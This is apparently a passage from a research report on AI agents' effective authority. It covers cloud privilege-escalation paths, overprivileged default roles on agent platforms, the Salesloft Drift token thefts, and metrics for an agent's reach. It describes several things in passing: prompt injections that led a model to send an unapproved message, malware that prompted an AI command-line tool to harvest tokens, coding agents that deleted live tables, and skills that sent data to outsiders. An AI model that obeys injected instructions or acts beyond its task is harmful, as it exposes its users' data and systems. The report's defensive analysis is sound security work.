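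The search resembles the earlier calculation of effective authority, except that some permissions let their holder create new connections. The software has to add those connections and search again. Hu and Khurshid distinguish five ways to gain permissions in AWS:

- **Request:** attach a new policy to oneself.
- **Delegation:** have another service grant the permissions, for example by updating a deployment that changes a function's role.
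- **Inheritance:** join a group or take on a role that already has the permissions.
- **Code execution:** run code in a program that has them.
- **Credential takeover:** create a new access key or password for another user.

They reviewed the more than 14,000 operations that AWS supports and grouped the relevant ones into 219 templates, each describing how permissions can move from one type of entity to another. Their program applies the templates until it finds no further permissions. It always finishes because the number of permissions is finite and each step can only add to a principal's permissions. The program analyzed the larger of the two real configurations within 40 seconds.

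The researchers compared it with three public tools on accounts that each contained a known escalation path. These are the shares of paths that each tool missed:

| Tool | 500 generated accounts | 31 public examples | 2 real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

PMapper mainly follows connections between users and roles, so it misses paths that run through code or other services. Pacu and Cloudsplaining check for a fixed list of known patterns. The two real accounts contained paths of at least five steps, which none of the three tools could follow.

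TAC's perfect score should be read with some caution. A language model wrote the 500 generated accounts from much of the same documentation and research that Hu and Khurshid used for their templates, so the test was likely to suit their tool. The real accounts are better evidence, but there were only two. Every account contained a path, so the tests could not measure how often a tool raises false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that false alarms cannot happen, since each reported path consists of documented steps that the configuration permits.

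TAC also has a version for firms that do not want to show an outside auditor all their policies. The firm chooses which entities to disclose and may refuse any question about them. With up to 100 questions, this version missed 27% of the paths in the generated accounts, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. It found both real paths within 60 questions.

Independent work also found large gaps in the public tools. Datadog Security Labs documented 65 escalation paths in AWS, 27 of which were missed by every open-source tool it evaluated. PMapper misses a path through AgentCore in which a principal passes a role to a new code interpreter and then runs code there. *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, a comparison on haitmg.pl by the maker of a competing tool, reports that Cloudsplaining found 20 of 32 paths and PMapper found 14. Hu and Khurshid's tests ranked these two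 tools in the opposite order. A tool's score evidently depends on which paths the test includes, so a clean result from one tool is weak evidence that an account has no escalation paths.

A role's permissions are also hard to determine because they depend on more than the role's own policies. *SkyEye* (2025) lists five layers that AWS evaluates, including policies on individual resources, limits for a whole organization and restrictions on a single session. A tool that reads only the role's policies may report a path that another layer blocks, or miss access that a bucket's own policy allows.

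These tools also leave out part of an agent's transitive reach. Hu and Khurshid count an escalation as successful only when the untrusted party obtains the target permission, so in Miller's terms they measure permission rather than authority. A firm has to separately add connections between agents to the graph.

### How common escalation paths are

In data from September 2024, Datadog found that 2.8% of its customers' AWS virtual machines had permissions that would let an attacker gain full control of the account by escalating privileges. That is more than twice the share that already had administrator permissions. This is a share of machines, not accounts, and a firm may have hundreds of machines in one account, so the share of accounts with at least one such machine could be much higher.

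Tenable found that 18% of organizations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could take on. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, 70% of the roles for agents were inactive. An agent with permission to pass an inactive role could still put it to use. According to Voice&Data, Tenable collected the data for its AI findings between April and December 2025. Both companies sell cloud security products, and the systems they observed may differ from cloud accounts in general.

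### Default roles on agent platforms

Managed agent platforms create roles automatically so that developers can start quickly. Researchers examining these roles in 2025 and 2026 found that some had far more access than one agent needs.

In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on the starter toolkit for AgentCore. The toolkit could create a role for each new agent, but it applied many of the permissions to the whole AWS account instead of that agent's own resources. An agent with this role could:

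- read and change the memories of other agents
- download the software packages of other agents and unrelated programs
- run code in any code interpreter, with that interpreter's permissions
- start any other agent, including more privileged ones

To use another agent's memory, an attacker needed its identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 showed that the attacker could download the other agent's software package and find the identifier there. Permission to download packages therefore removed the memories' only protection. The attack requires control of one agent first, but that could be the least important agent in the account.

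Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation and recommended that customers write a narrower role for each production agent.

On Google's Vertex AI platform, the excessive permissions belonged to a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its services can work in a customer's project. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) describes how researchers built an AI agent with a tool that revealed the credentials of the service agent it ran under. With those credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted software from Google's own repositories, though Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production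 versions. The credentials also had broad scopes for Gmail and Google Drive, but the service agent lacked the permissions needed to open anyone's mail or files.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses. It advises customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account that has only the necessary permissions. Unit 42 notes that Google has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

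Unit 42 deployed its agent itself, so its experiment does not show who else could have done so. In *Double Agent*, a January report from the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that a user who could update an existing Vertex AI agent could add code to one of its tools and obtain the service agent's credentials. The service agent had permission to read the project's storage, even if the user did not. On a related Google service for large computing jobs, a user with a read-only role could get full control of a cluster's main machine and then use its service agent to read and change stored data.

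Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. That reply is hard to accept for the second case, because people who assign a read-only role do not expect it to let anyone change data. The researchers recommend restricting who can update agents and checking which users with read-only roles can reach such clusters.

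Both providers responded mainly with documentation and advice, which help only customers who read and follow them. Datadog's data suggest that safe defaults work better. In April 2023, AWS began automatically blocking public access to new storage buckets, and by September 2024 such blocks covered 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. Convenient but risky defaults also tend to persist. In its 2026 report, Datadog found that 97% of organizations using Microsoft's Azure Foundry, a platform for AI services, had kept the long-lived keys that the platform creates by default.

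## How intruders expand access with valid credentials

The tokens, keys and roles that let agents act also work for an intruder who gets hold of them. In incident data from 2025, intruders most often broke in through software flaws, but once inside, they relied much more on credentials they found. Some companies that sell identity products blur these two stages, so it matters which stage each figure describes.

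### How intruders first get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, and counts a case as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party. *M-Trends 2026* draws on the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025.

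| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing and similar deception | 22% | 17% | 38% |
| Break-in at another organization | Not separate | 5% | 17% |

Verizon's percentages are shares of 19,905 breaches, leaving out those that involved only mistakes or insider misuse. Mandiant's overall figures are shares of the investigations in which it could identify the first step. The deception row sums each publisher's categories, such as email and voice phishing, and the publishers' definitions do not match exactly.

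Software flaws clearly lead in both reports. Credential abuse led Verizon's previous edition with 22% but has since dropped to 13%. Part of the drop comes from a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. According to Descope, which sells login software, credential abuse would have been 16% under the old method. Mandiant's share for stolen credentials also fell, from 16% to 9%, so the decline is probably real.

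In the cloud cases, by contrast, software flaws account for only 6%, and most of the other routes depend on someone's existing access. In one campaign, callers persuaded employees to approve an attacker's version of a legitimate application. This gave the application a valid OAuth grant, which the attackers used to export company data. Agents' connectors mostly link to cloud services, so these cases are a closer comparison for agents than the overall figures.

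Verizon finds third parties involved in 48% of breaches and Mandiant in 5%, but the two reports count different things. Verizon's figure, which Descope gives as a share of 13,341 breaches, includes any breach that involved a flaw in a supplier's software. Mandiant counts only cases in which the intruder got in through another organization they had already broken into. Neither figure measures how often intruders use a supplier's tokens.

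### What they do once inside

Verizon also counts breaches that involved credential abuse at any point. Descope reports this figure as 39% of 20,023 breaches, compared with 13% in which credential abuse was the first step. That leaves about 5,200 breaches (26%) in which intruders abused credentials only after a different first step.

This difference is an imperfect measure of expansion. It includes some logins that are still part of getting in, such as when an intruder tricks an employee into revealing her password and then logs in with it. It also leaves out intruders who entered with one stolen password and used others later.

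The 39% figure is good evidence that credential abuse is common, but not that it is more common than the use of software flaws. Two identity vendors make the stronger claim. Descope concludes that credentials are "still on top", and Push Security calls credential abuse the most pervasive technique in the data. Descope's chart compares the 39%, which counts credential abuse at any point, with 31% for software flaws, which counts only flaws used as the first step.

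Mandiant's list of techniques offers a better view of the later stages:

| Technique | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Logging in to other machines through remote services | 30.6% |
| Extracting credentials from an operating system | 13.6% |
| Finding unprotected credentials, for example in files | 10.4% |
| Using an application's access token | 5.3% |
| Exploiting a software flaw to gain more privileges | 1.0% |

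The spacing of Mandiant's percentages implies a total of about 412 investigations, so the last row represents about four investigations and the row above it about 22. One investigation can appear in several rows. Investigators may also miss some techniques, and an exploit that leaves few traces is easier to miss than a login that a server recorded. Even so, the large gap between 30.6% and 1.0% suggests that intruders seldom need a second software flaw.

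Mandiant also found that intruders had used valid accounts in 17% of its investigations, but it lists the same figure under initial entry and three later purposes, so readers cannot tell how many of those cases involved expanding access.

UNC5221, a group that Mandiant links to China, broke into companies through previously unknown flaws in a VPN product, the software that lets employees connect from outside. The group found credentials in the VPN device's configuration files and used them to log in like an employee. It then searched command histories and internal documents for more passwords. In one case it copied a backup of the system that stored the company's most powerful credentials and analyzed the copy elsewhere. Verizon and Mandiant would both classify such an intrusion as a software exploit because of its first step, although the intruders needed credentials for nearly everything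 that followed.

Leaked passwords are weaker evidence that attackers used valid credentials. Citing Verizon's data, Descope reports that 73% of ransomware victims had a credential leak, or an infection with password-stealing software, within the year. But small organizations had a median of seven leaks a year and large ones about 20, so many victims would have had a recent leak even if the attackers never used it.

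### The identity snowball

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, gave this kind of expansion a name, the identity snowball. Each machine that an intruder takes over yields credentials for more machines. They explain it with Kerberos, a login system that many companies use:

1. Alice logs in to her computer. It receives a ticket that lets it act for her, so she doesn't have to enter her password again.
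2. An intruder takes over the computer and uses her ticket to reach other machines.
3. On every machine where Alice is an administrator, he can install software and take control.
4. He collects the tickets of the people logged in to those machines, or waits for others to log in, and starts again.

An intruder who controls a computer can make any request the computer can make for a logged-in user, without needing a flaw in Kerberos.

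Dunagan and colleagues measured the risk in one large organization, using eight and a half days of records from March 2007. They drew a graph of the organization's 197,631 machines, 91,563 user accounts and 62,725 security groups, which give all their members the same permissions. About 4.5 million arrows connected these items, each meaning that whoever controlled the first item could control the second. For example, an arrow ran from a machine to every account that had logged in there, and from an account to every machine it administered.

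They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who waits will eventually get their tickets. The researchers also tried assumptions that favored the defenders, in which every ticket disappeared right after the login and no login happened twice. Even then, an intruder could reach more than 700 machines within a day from a typical starting point.

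Heat-ray, the researchers' software, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. It proposes changes, learns from which ones an administrator accepts, and proposes more. The researchers compared it with two simpler rules:

| Change to the graph | Starting machines, of 1,000, that could still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
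| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Remove the administrator rights of 167 large groups | About 500 |
| Limit powerful accounts to one machine each | About 780 |
| Apply both simpler rules | About 240 |

The first round needed at most 78 changes. Some removed administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. Others replaced maintenance scripts that used one powerful account to log in to many machines, which exposed that account's ticket on all of them. A safer script could do the same job through a temporary account on each machine, and converting one existing script took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

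Later rounds brought smaller gains and mostly restricted where administrators could log in. Over ten rounds, the researchers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. Their breakdown by type adds up to 2,217, perhaps because some changes fit two types. The simpler rules did worse because they considered only how many members, machines or logins a group or account had, not where it lay in the graph. An account with few permissions can matter a great deal if it links two otherwise separate parts of a company.

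These results are calculations about one organization, not observations of an attack. Firewalls or network rules might have stopped an intruder at some of the arrows. In 2009, the researchers knew of no such attack on a large company's internal network.

SpecterOps (2025) describes a later attack of this kind, in which a group called Storm-0501 repeatedly stole credentials until it controlled a company's whole Windows network. The group then entered the cloud through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronized this network with Microsoft's cloud login service, and deployed ransomware. SpecterOps argues that tools for managing access rights could not have stopped the spread, because they cover only explicit permissions and the first use of a credential. SpecterOps benefits from this conclusion because it sells software that maps attack paths. But its point about explicit permissions agrees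 with the Heat-ray results, in which most of the danger came from combinations of individually reasonable grants.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, intruders used tokens from one supplier, Salesloft, to enter the systems of hundreds of its customers. Salesloft's product Drift runs an AI chatbot on company websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, as an agent's connectors do.

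The law firm McDermott's client notice, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that Salesloft confirmed the intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025. They stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the intruders also took refresh tokens. The short life of an access token would therefore have offered little protection.

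The intruders used the tokens against Salesforce customers from at least August 8 to August 18. CyberInsider reports that they ran structured queries and exported records of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the exported text for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake databases. People include such secrets in support cases when asking for technical help. A token that only allowed reading Salesforce records could therefore help the intruders get into a company's cloud account, as in the next round of an identity snowball.

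Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that on August 9 the intruders also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through a related product, Drift Email. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure does not show how many lost data or had further systems broken into.

Several companies had to act to cut off the access:

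- **August 20:** Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce. Salesforce later disabled every Salesloft integration, according to the security company Field Effect, and removed Drift from its app marketplace.
- **August 26:** Google publicly described the thefts.
- **August 28:** Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift Email. It revoked the affected tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.

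In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who read only that notice had no reason to check for stolen data or replace the passwords in their support cases. Revoking the Drift tokens did not cancel those passwords or the Amazon and Snowflake credentials the intruders were looking for. Wiz therefore advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, not only Salesforce.

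Google found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine and belonged to an application that each customer had approved. The intruders used Drift's tokens to make the requests themselves rather than misleading Drift into making them, so Drift was not a confused deputy. Sender-constrained tokens would have blocked the intruders unless they had also stolen Drift's key.

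According to Descope, Verizon uses the case as its typical example of a third-party breach and attributes such incidents to weak authentication, old credentials and excessive permissions. Mandiant describes another group, UNC6564, that also used previously stolen application tokens to enter companies' systems in 2025. The group worked from rented cloud servers so that its requests would blend in with ordinary traffic.

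Victims find such thefts hard to detect. In Mandiant's figures, investigators saw intruders use an application's token in about 22 cases but saw the theft itself in only about one, probably because it often happens at a supplier, where the customer keeps no logs.

### What carries over to agents

Taking over an agent could save an intruder several rounds of credential theft. On an ordinary computer, he may have to wait for an administrator to log in. An agent that handles mail, files and payments may already hold tokens for all three, along with refresh tokens that last for months. A company that runs such agents for many customers is in much the same position as Salesloft, because a break-in could expose every customer's connections.

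Secrets like those in the Salesforce records can also widen an agent's access. Suppose a firm's assistant can read support cases but no other records, and has a tool that can send web requests. If one case contains a working key to the firm's cloud account, the assistant's effective authority may include that account. A review of its scopes would not reveal this, because the key is in the text it reads.

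Intruders have also begun to use their victims' AI tools to look for credentials. Mandiant investigated malware called QUIETVAULT, which spread through a compromised package for programmers. It checked whether the victim's computer had a command-line AI tool and, if so, gave the tool a prepared prompt to search for configuration files. It then tried to collect access tokens for GitHub and for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and copy them to a public repository. The AI tool was a confused deputy, but it probably added more convenience than authority, because malware running under the user's account could usually have searched the same files itself.

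The incident figures are a poor guide to how often agents will cause harm, because they mostly cover cases where people stole credentials or persuaded someone to grant access. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. If a stranger's invoice leads a firm's AI assistant to pay him, nobody has stolen a credential, so an investigator might not classify the payment as credential abuse, and the firm might not notice it at all.

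The snowball graph also assumes more control than a prompt injection usually gives. An intruder who takes over a computer can use every ticket on it however he likes, while a stranger who misleads an agent can only get it to make calls that its tools allow, and the tokens behind those calls may never reach the model. Like Miller's topology-based bound, a graph of agents that treats every connection as full control can therefore overstate what the stranger can do. But the stranger may only need to send an email, which is easier than taking over a computer.

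Replacing credentials helps much less when nobody has stolen them. After the Drift thefts, a customer could revoke the stolen token and issue a new one that the intruders did not have. But an assistant misled by one invoice can be misled just as easily by the next after it gets a new token, and an agent that misuses its access on purpose can keep doing so.

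## Measuring how far an agent's authority reaches

To limit the damage from a misled agent, a firm first has to know what the agent can reach. The agent's explicit grants do not show this, and neither does a log of its calls, which leaves out what it could have done but didn't. Researchers have proposed several measures of an agent's authority but have tested them mainly in simulations and invented examples.

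### Granted, reachable, needed and used

An auditor would have to establish four things about an agent:

- **Granted:** its explicit grants.
- **Reachable:** its effective authority.
- **Needed:** the permissions that its current task requires.
- **Used:** the permissions it has exercised.

These are comparable only if they are in the same units. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe effective authority as a set of pairs, each consisting of an operation and a resource, such as reading one code repository. If the auditor lists all four in this form, the differences between them have distinct meanings:

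| Difference | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Reachable but not granted | Transitive reach |
| Reachable but not needed | What an injection or a mistake could misuse |
| Granted but not used | Permissions that may be safe to remove |
| Used but not needed | Actions that went beyond the task |

An agent may still need an unused permission, such as one for a tax payment it makes once a year. It may also be unable to use a permission it has been granted. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) point out in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that a control which reliably blocks an action removes that action from the agent's effective authority.

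Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that uses GitHub with an older type of token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works in each, the assistant has access to about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two of them, both read-only. A log of a well-behaved session would contain only those two.

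### Counting unneeded permissions at each step

An agent's needs change during a task, so comparing its permissions with its needs only at the start can miss permissions it keeps after it stops needing them. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures. Capability-Step Exposure (CSE) adds up the reachable permissions that each step does not need. Residual Privilege Debt (RPD) counts the permissions that remain reachable after the task ends. "Capability" here means a permission, not an object capability.

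For a task with T steps, let A(t) be the permissions reachable just before step t, and P(t) those the step needs. Then

CSE = |A(1) ∖ P(1)| + … + |A(T) ∖ P(T)|

RPD = |A(T+1)|

where A ∖ P means the items in A that are not in P, and the bars mean the number of items.

In their example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one permission. The table shows how many unneeded permissions the agent has at each step under three policies:

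| Policy | Read | Change | Send | CSE | RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Grant each on first use and keep it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grant each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can complete the task under all three policies. MCP's step-up authorization resembles the middle policy, because the client keeps its earlier scopes whenever it requests another scope.

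Granting permissions on first use halves the CSE, but only by removing those the agent received too early. Yu and colleagues separately count stale permissions, which the agent needed earlier but will not need again. Both policies that keep permissions score 3 on this count, because one permission (reading) is stale at the second step and two (reading and changing) are stale at the third.

### What the CreepScope tests found

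Yu and colleagues applied these measures to 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering file storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a policy called Full Access, which gives the agent every permission listed for that type of work. These are the averages without an attack:

| Policy | CSE | Stale part of CSE | RPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Grant the task's permissions at the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
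| Grant each on first use and keep it | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Grant each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exposure under Full Access is 117.33, of which 91.33 comes from permissions the task never needed, 13 from permissions granted too early, and 13 from stale permissions. Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs therefore removes most of the exposure, but none of the part from stale permissions, which must expire or be revoked.

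The figures of 26 and 13 follow from the lengths of the workflows. If each of T steps needs a different permission, granting them all at the start gives a CSE of T(T−1), and granting each on first use gives half that. An even mix of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps averages exactly 26 and 13. The same formula gives 380 for a 20-step task, so lasting permissions raise CSE much more in long tasks. The Full Access figure depends on how many spare permissions the researchers chose to list.

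They also ran a small live test in which the language model Qwen2 7B had to read an email, draft a message, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved message contained an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model tried to send it all 12 times. The extra message went out in all 9 runs with lasting permissions and in none of the 3 where permissions expired after each step. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

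The three runs under each policy produced the same sequence of actions, so they provide little more evidence than a single run would. The attack also came just after the permission to send had expired. The software mostly checked permission names, not call arguments, so an injection that altered the text of the approved message would probably have worked under every policy.

The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, working backward from the intended result, so the scores do not reflect real work. The software also used an oracle, in effect an answer key, to identify the permission each step needed. A real system would have to work this out itself, and Yu and colleagues present the zero scores as a best case.

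The simulator's main limitation for measuring transitive reach is that it has no delegation. No tool or agent in it has a credential of its own, so granted and reachable authority are equal by construction. The formulas would work with a larger reachable set, but the tests don't show how large that set is in practice.

Counting steps also ignores how long each one takes. An agent may keep a permission for a second, or for a whole weekend while it waits for approval. Parkinson and colleagues propose measuring authority-time, which multiplies the authority an agent has above its normal baseline by how long it has it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. In their illustration, an agent repairing some software has read access for 12 minutes and write access for the last 6, which gives

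12 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 30.

Taking both permissions for 20 minutes would give a score of 80. But the baseline counts as zero, so an agent with a generous baseline could score well. The component that issues credentials can measure only what it has issued. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss the authority added by credentials inside tools, tokens that tool servers keep, and confused deputies.

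### Blast radius by count and by harm

Security engineers use "blast radius" for how much a single failure or break-in could affect. The simplest version is a count. *MemSentry* (2026), which concerns attacks on agents' stored memories, calculates the share of a system's components that a change could reach directly or through other components:

attack radius = components reached ÷ all components

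By this measure, the invoice assistant that reached four of the firm's five resources scores 80%. If the firm added 95 archived folders that the assistant could not open, the assistant's score would fall to 4%, although it could still empty the bank account. The score also depends on what the auditor counts as a resource, since the private equity firm's exposed database could count as one resource or as 8,385 separate tables.

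Weights can correct for some of this. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that repairs online services and estimates the damage a repair might do. For each service within reach, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the estimated probability that the repair will degrade it, and adds up the results. Traffic is a reasonable measure of the harm from an outage but a poor measure of authority, since a payroll file that someone opens once a month would get almost no weight.

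The system follows connections for only three hops because a pilot study found less than 2% of the degradation beyond that distance. The invoice assistant reaches the bank account in exactly three hops, through the subagent and the payment tool. If the chain had one more subagent, the system would miss the account.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, instead has a firm give each resource a weight from 0 to 1 for the harm that its misuse could cause. An agent's blast radius is then the set

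{permitted resources r : weight(r) ≤ limit − amount already used}.

Muruaga proves that the blast radius never grows along a chain of delegation, provided each agent inherits the amount that earlier agents used. But the blast radius can overstate what an agent can do. If 0.5 of the limit remains and five resources weigh 0.3 each, all five are included, although the agent can use only one before too little remains for another. The blast radius can also be too small, because it is drawn from the agent's recorded scope and omits any resource outside that scope that a tool can open with its own credential.

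A single weight per resource also does not distinguish reading a file from deleting it. It does not account for permissions that are more dangerous together, such as permission to request a payment and permission to read the approval code.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) measures how far apart two actions are in an organization's hierarchy and gives higher scores to sensitive resources. In its example, a pair of actions in finance and engineering scores about 0.22, and a pair in operations and the corporate division scores 0.875. The measure can reveal an agent that links departments meant to stay separate. But two actions on the same resource always score zero, even if one deletes the firm's only copy of its payroll file. Parisel states that the measure does not capture severity, and he uses a separate check for agents that can approve each other's access.

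Another approach keeps reach, severity and likelihood apart. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a formula that banks use for loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If each step has a probability h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1%, this is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. This growth is slightly slower than linear, although the paper describes it as faster.

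Estimating h is harder, as the paper acknowledges, because harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods to defeat past estimates. A firm can examine reach without knowing h, because reach depends mostly on how the firm has set up its systems. A list of the most harmful actions an agent can reach is probably more useful than any single score, because an administrator can act on each entry.

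### Building the graph for a real deployment

Yu and colleagues suggest reconstructing reachable authority from active tokens, the state of the policy system, delegated credentials and cached sessions. An auditor also has to examine the tools' code, which determines what they will do with those credentials. For the firm's assistant, the work could proceed as follows:

1. **List the explicit grants.** These include approved OAuth scopes, connected tools and the agent's own settings. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some coding agents' configuration files record which actions the agent may take without asking. Some developers keep these files in a separate personal repository, so checking the project alone can miss them.
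2. **Collect the live credentials.** For each token, record its holder, scopes, audience and expiry. A refresh token counts for everything it can obtain.
3. **Read the access policies.** For cloud roles, path-finding tools can do part of this.
4. **Examine the code of each tool.** Add an edge for each file, command, service or other agent the tool can use, and note whose credential it uses.
5. **Look for stored authorizations.** If a server reuses one user's authorization for later callers, add an edge from every program that can call the server.
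6. **Search the graph and test the results.** Try the most harmful paths with dummy data, since a control may block a path that looks open.

Software can help identify what access the code uses. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analyzed 2,562 MCP applications and found functions for network access in 1,438 and for system resources in 1,237. *AgentBound* (2025) includes a generator that lists which of 17 kinds of access an MCP server needs. Across 48 servers, its lists agreed with ones written by people on 787 of 816 entries. But they matched completely for only 28 servers, and a single missing entry can leave a path unnoticed. The lists also show that a server uses the network but not which accounts it can access there.

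Agent skills need the same examination. A skill is a package of instructions and sometimes scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a task. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a skill runs in the agent's existing session, with the agent's files, network access and credentials. Its list of approved tools is optional and does not have to cover everything the skill might do.

Some edges can't be seen from outside. If another company runs the MCP server, the firm usually cannot inspect its code, the tokens it keeps or its connections to other services. Test requests may not help, because a server that caches authorization can look normal to its legitimate user. Huang and colleagues explain that these servers often receive the caller's identity only indirectly, through a model, so even their operators may have no reliable record of the caller. An outside agent is even harder to map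 because its operator can add tools without telling anyone.

Other edges do not exist until the agent runs. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers permitted calls that return a resource or principal not yet in the graph. An agent might create a shared folder, start a subagent or find a working key in a support case. An auditor should therefore date the graph and mark unknown connections instead of leaving them out. Searching the graph once with only the confirmed edges and again with the suspected ones added would show how much the result depends on the suspected edges.

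Salomon and colleagues describe an anonymized case that shows why the sources have to be combined. Three developers had turned off approval of individual commands in their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in live systems. The developers had made these temporary tables themselves and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost no data.

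The reviewers worked this out from the agents' settings, session records and database logs. They would not have found the database access from the settings alone, or learned from the database permissions alone that an agent could use them without approval. The controls did not distinguish temporary tables from critical ones.

Salomon and colleagues recommend recording when such a combination began, which agents and credentials it affects, and which tests later confirmed the fix. They work for Bluebear Security, which sells security software for coding agents. They do not present the case as evidence of how common the problem is.

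### Field data on excess permissions

The most detailed academic data concern ordinary cloud programs. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) studied 789 open-source applications that run small functions on Amazon's cloud. It compared the permissions in each application's configuration with those its code appeared to need. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1, and 47.7% had more than they needed.

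The averages are far higher, at 683 granted and 2.4 needed, because a few broad grants can each cover thousands of operations. The paper's introduction gives different averages, 419 and 1.55, so the medians are a safer guide. Some permissions can help a program gain further access, and 93 applications had these but only 19 needed them.

Functions often get excess permissions because they share one set, and agents that share a role would have the same problem. In 88.6% of the applications, all functions had the same permissions. One task-management program had five functions that each needed a single permission, but all five received the same six. A function that only needed to list tasks could therefore also delete them.

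The analysis infers which permissions an application needs from its code rather than from observed use. It misses calls that go through some third-party libraries or directly over the web. In tests of case-study applications with reduced permissions, one function stopped working because the analysis had missed such a call. The method also suits fixed programs better than agents, whose needs depend on the task and on the model's choices.

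Other automated accounts show a similar pattern. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which run jobs such as software tests, had excessive permissions. They also cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure comes from a company that sells identity software, and the unused permissions may still have been necessary.

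The closest large study of agents, *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures actions instead of permissions. It examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, generated tasks for each suspicious skill, and ran the skill with and without the action in question. An action counted as excessive if the request did not authorize it or if the skill could complete the task without it. The study confirmed at least one excessive action in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%. One skill for showing a user's work sessions also sent the report to an outside Telegram account and collected details about the computer. Because the tasks were synthetic, the study does not measure how often users trigger such actions.

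Agents also choose tools with more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite research by Yang, Bu and colleagues in which 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of 544 test scenarios. Such choices matter more as agents rely less on read-only tools. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that, in Stein's analysis of 177,436 MCP tools, those that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

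### The gap that nobody has reported

No published study that measures the gap between explicit grants and effective authority across deployed agents has come to light. Companies that run agents may have such figures for their own systems. The available studies each measure something else:

| Study | What it compares | Why it does not measure the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Reachable and needed | Granted and reachable are equal by construction |
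| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | Granted and needed | Covers ordinary programs and not what they reach through others |
| Wu and colleagues, on skills | Used and needed | Uses generated tasks and does not examine grants |
| Li and colleagues | What tool code can do | Does not examine what anyone granted |
| Salomon and colleagues | Reachable and authorized | Describes one case |

The Heat-ray study calculated transitive reach in a real organization, but it covered people's computers and accounts in 2007. Its method would suit agents if researchers could get the necessary records, which may be spread across the firm, its cloud provider and the companies behind its connectors.

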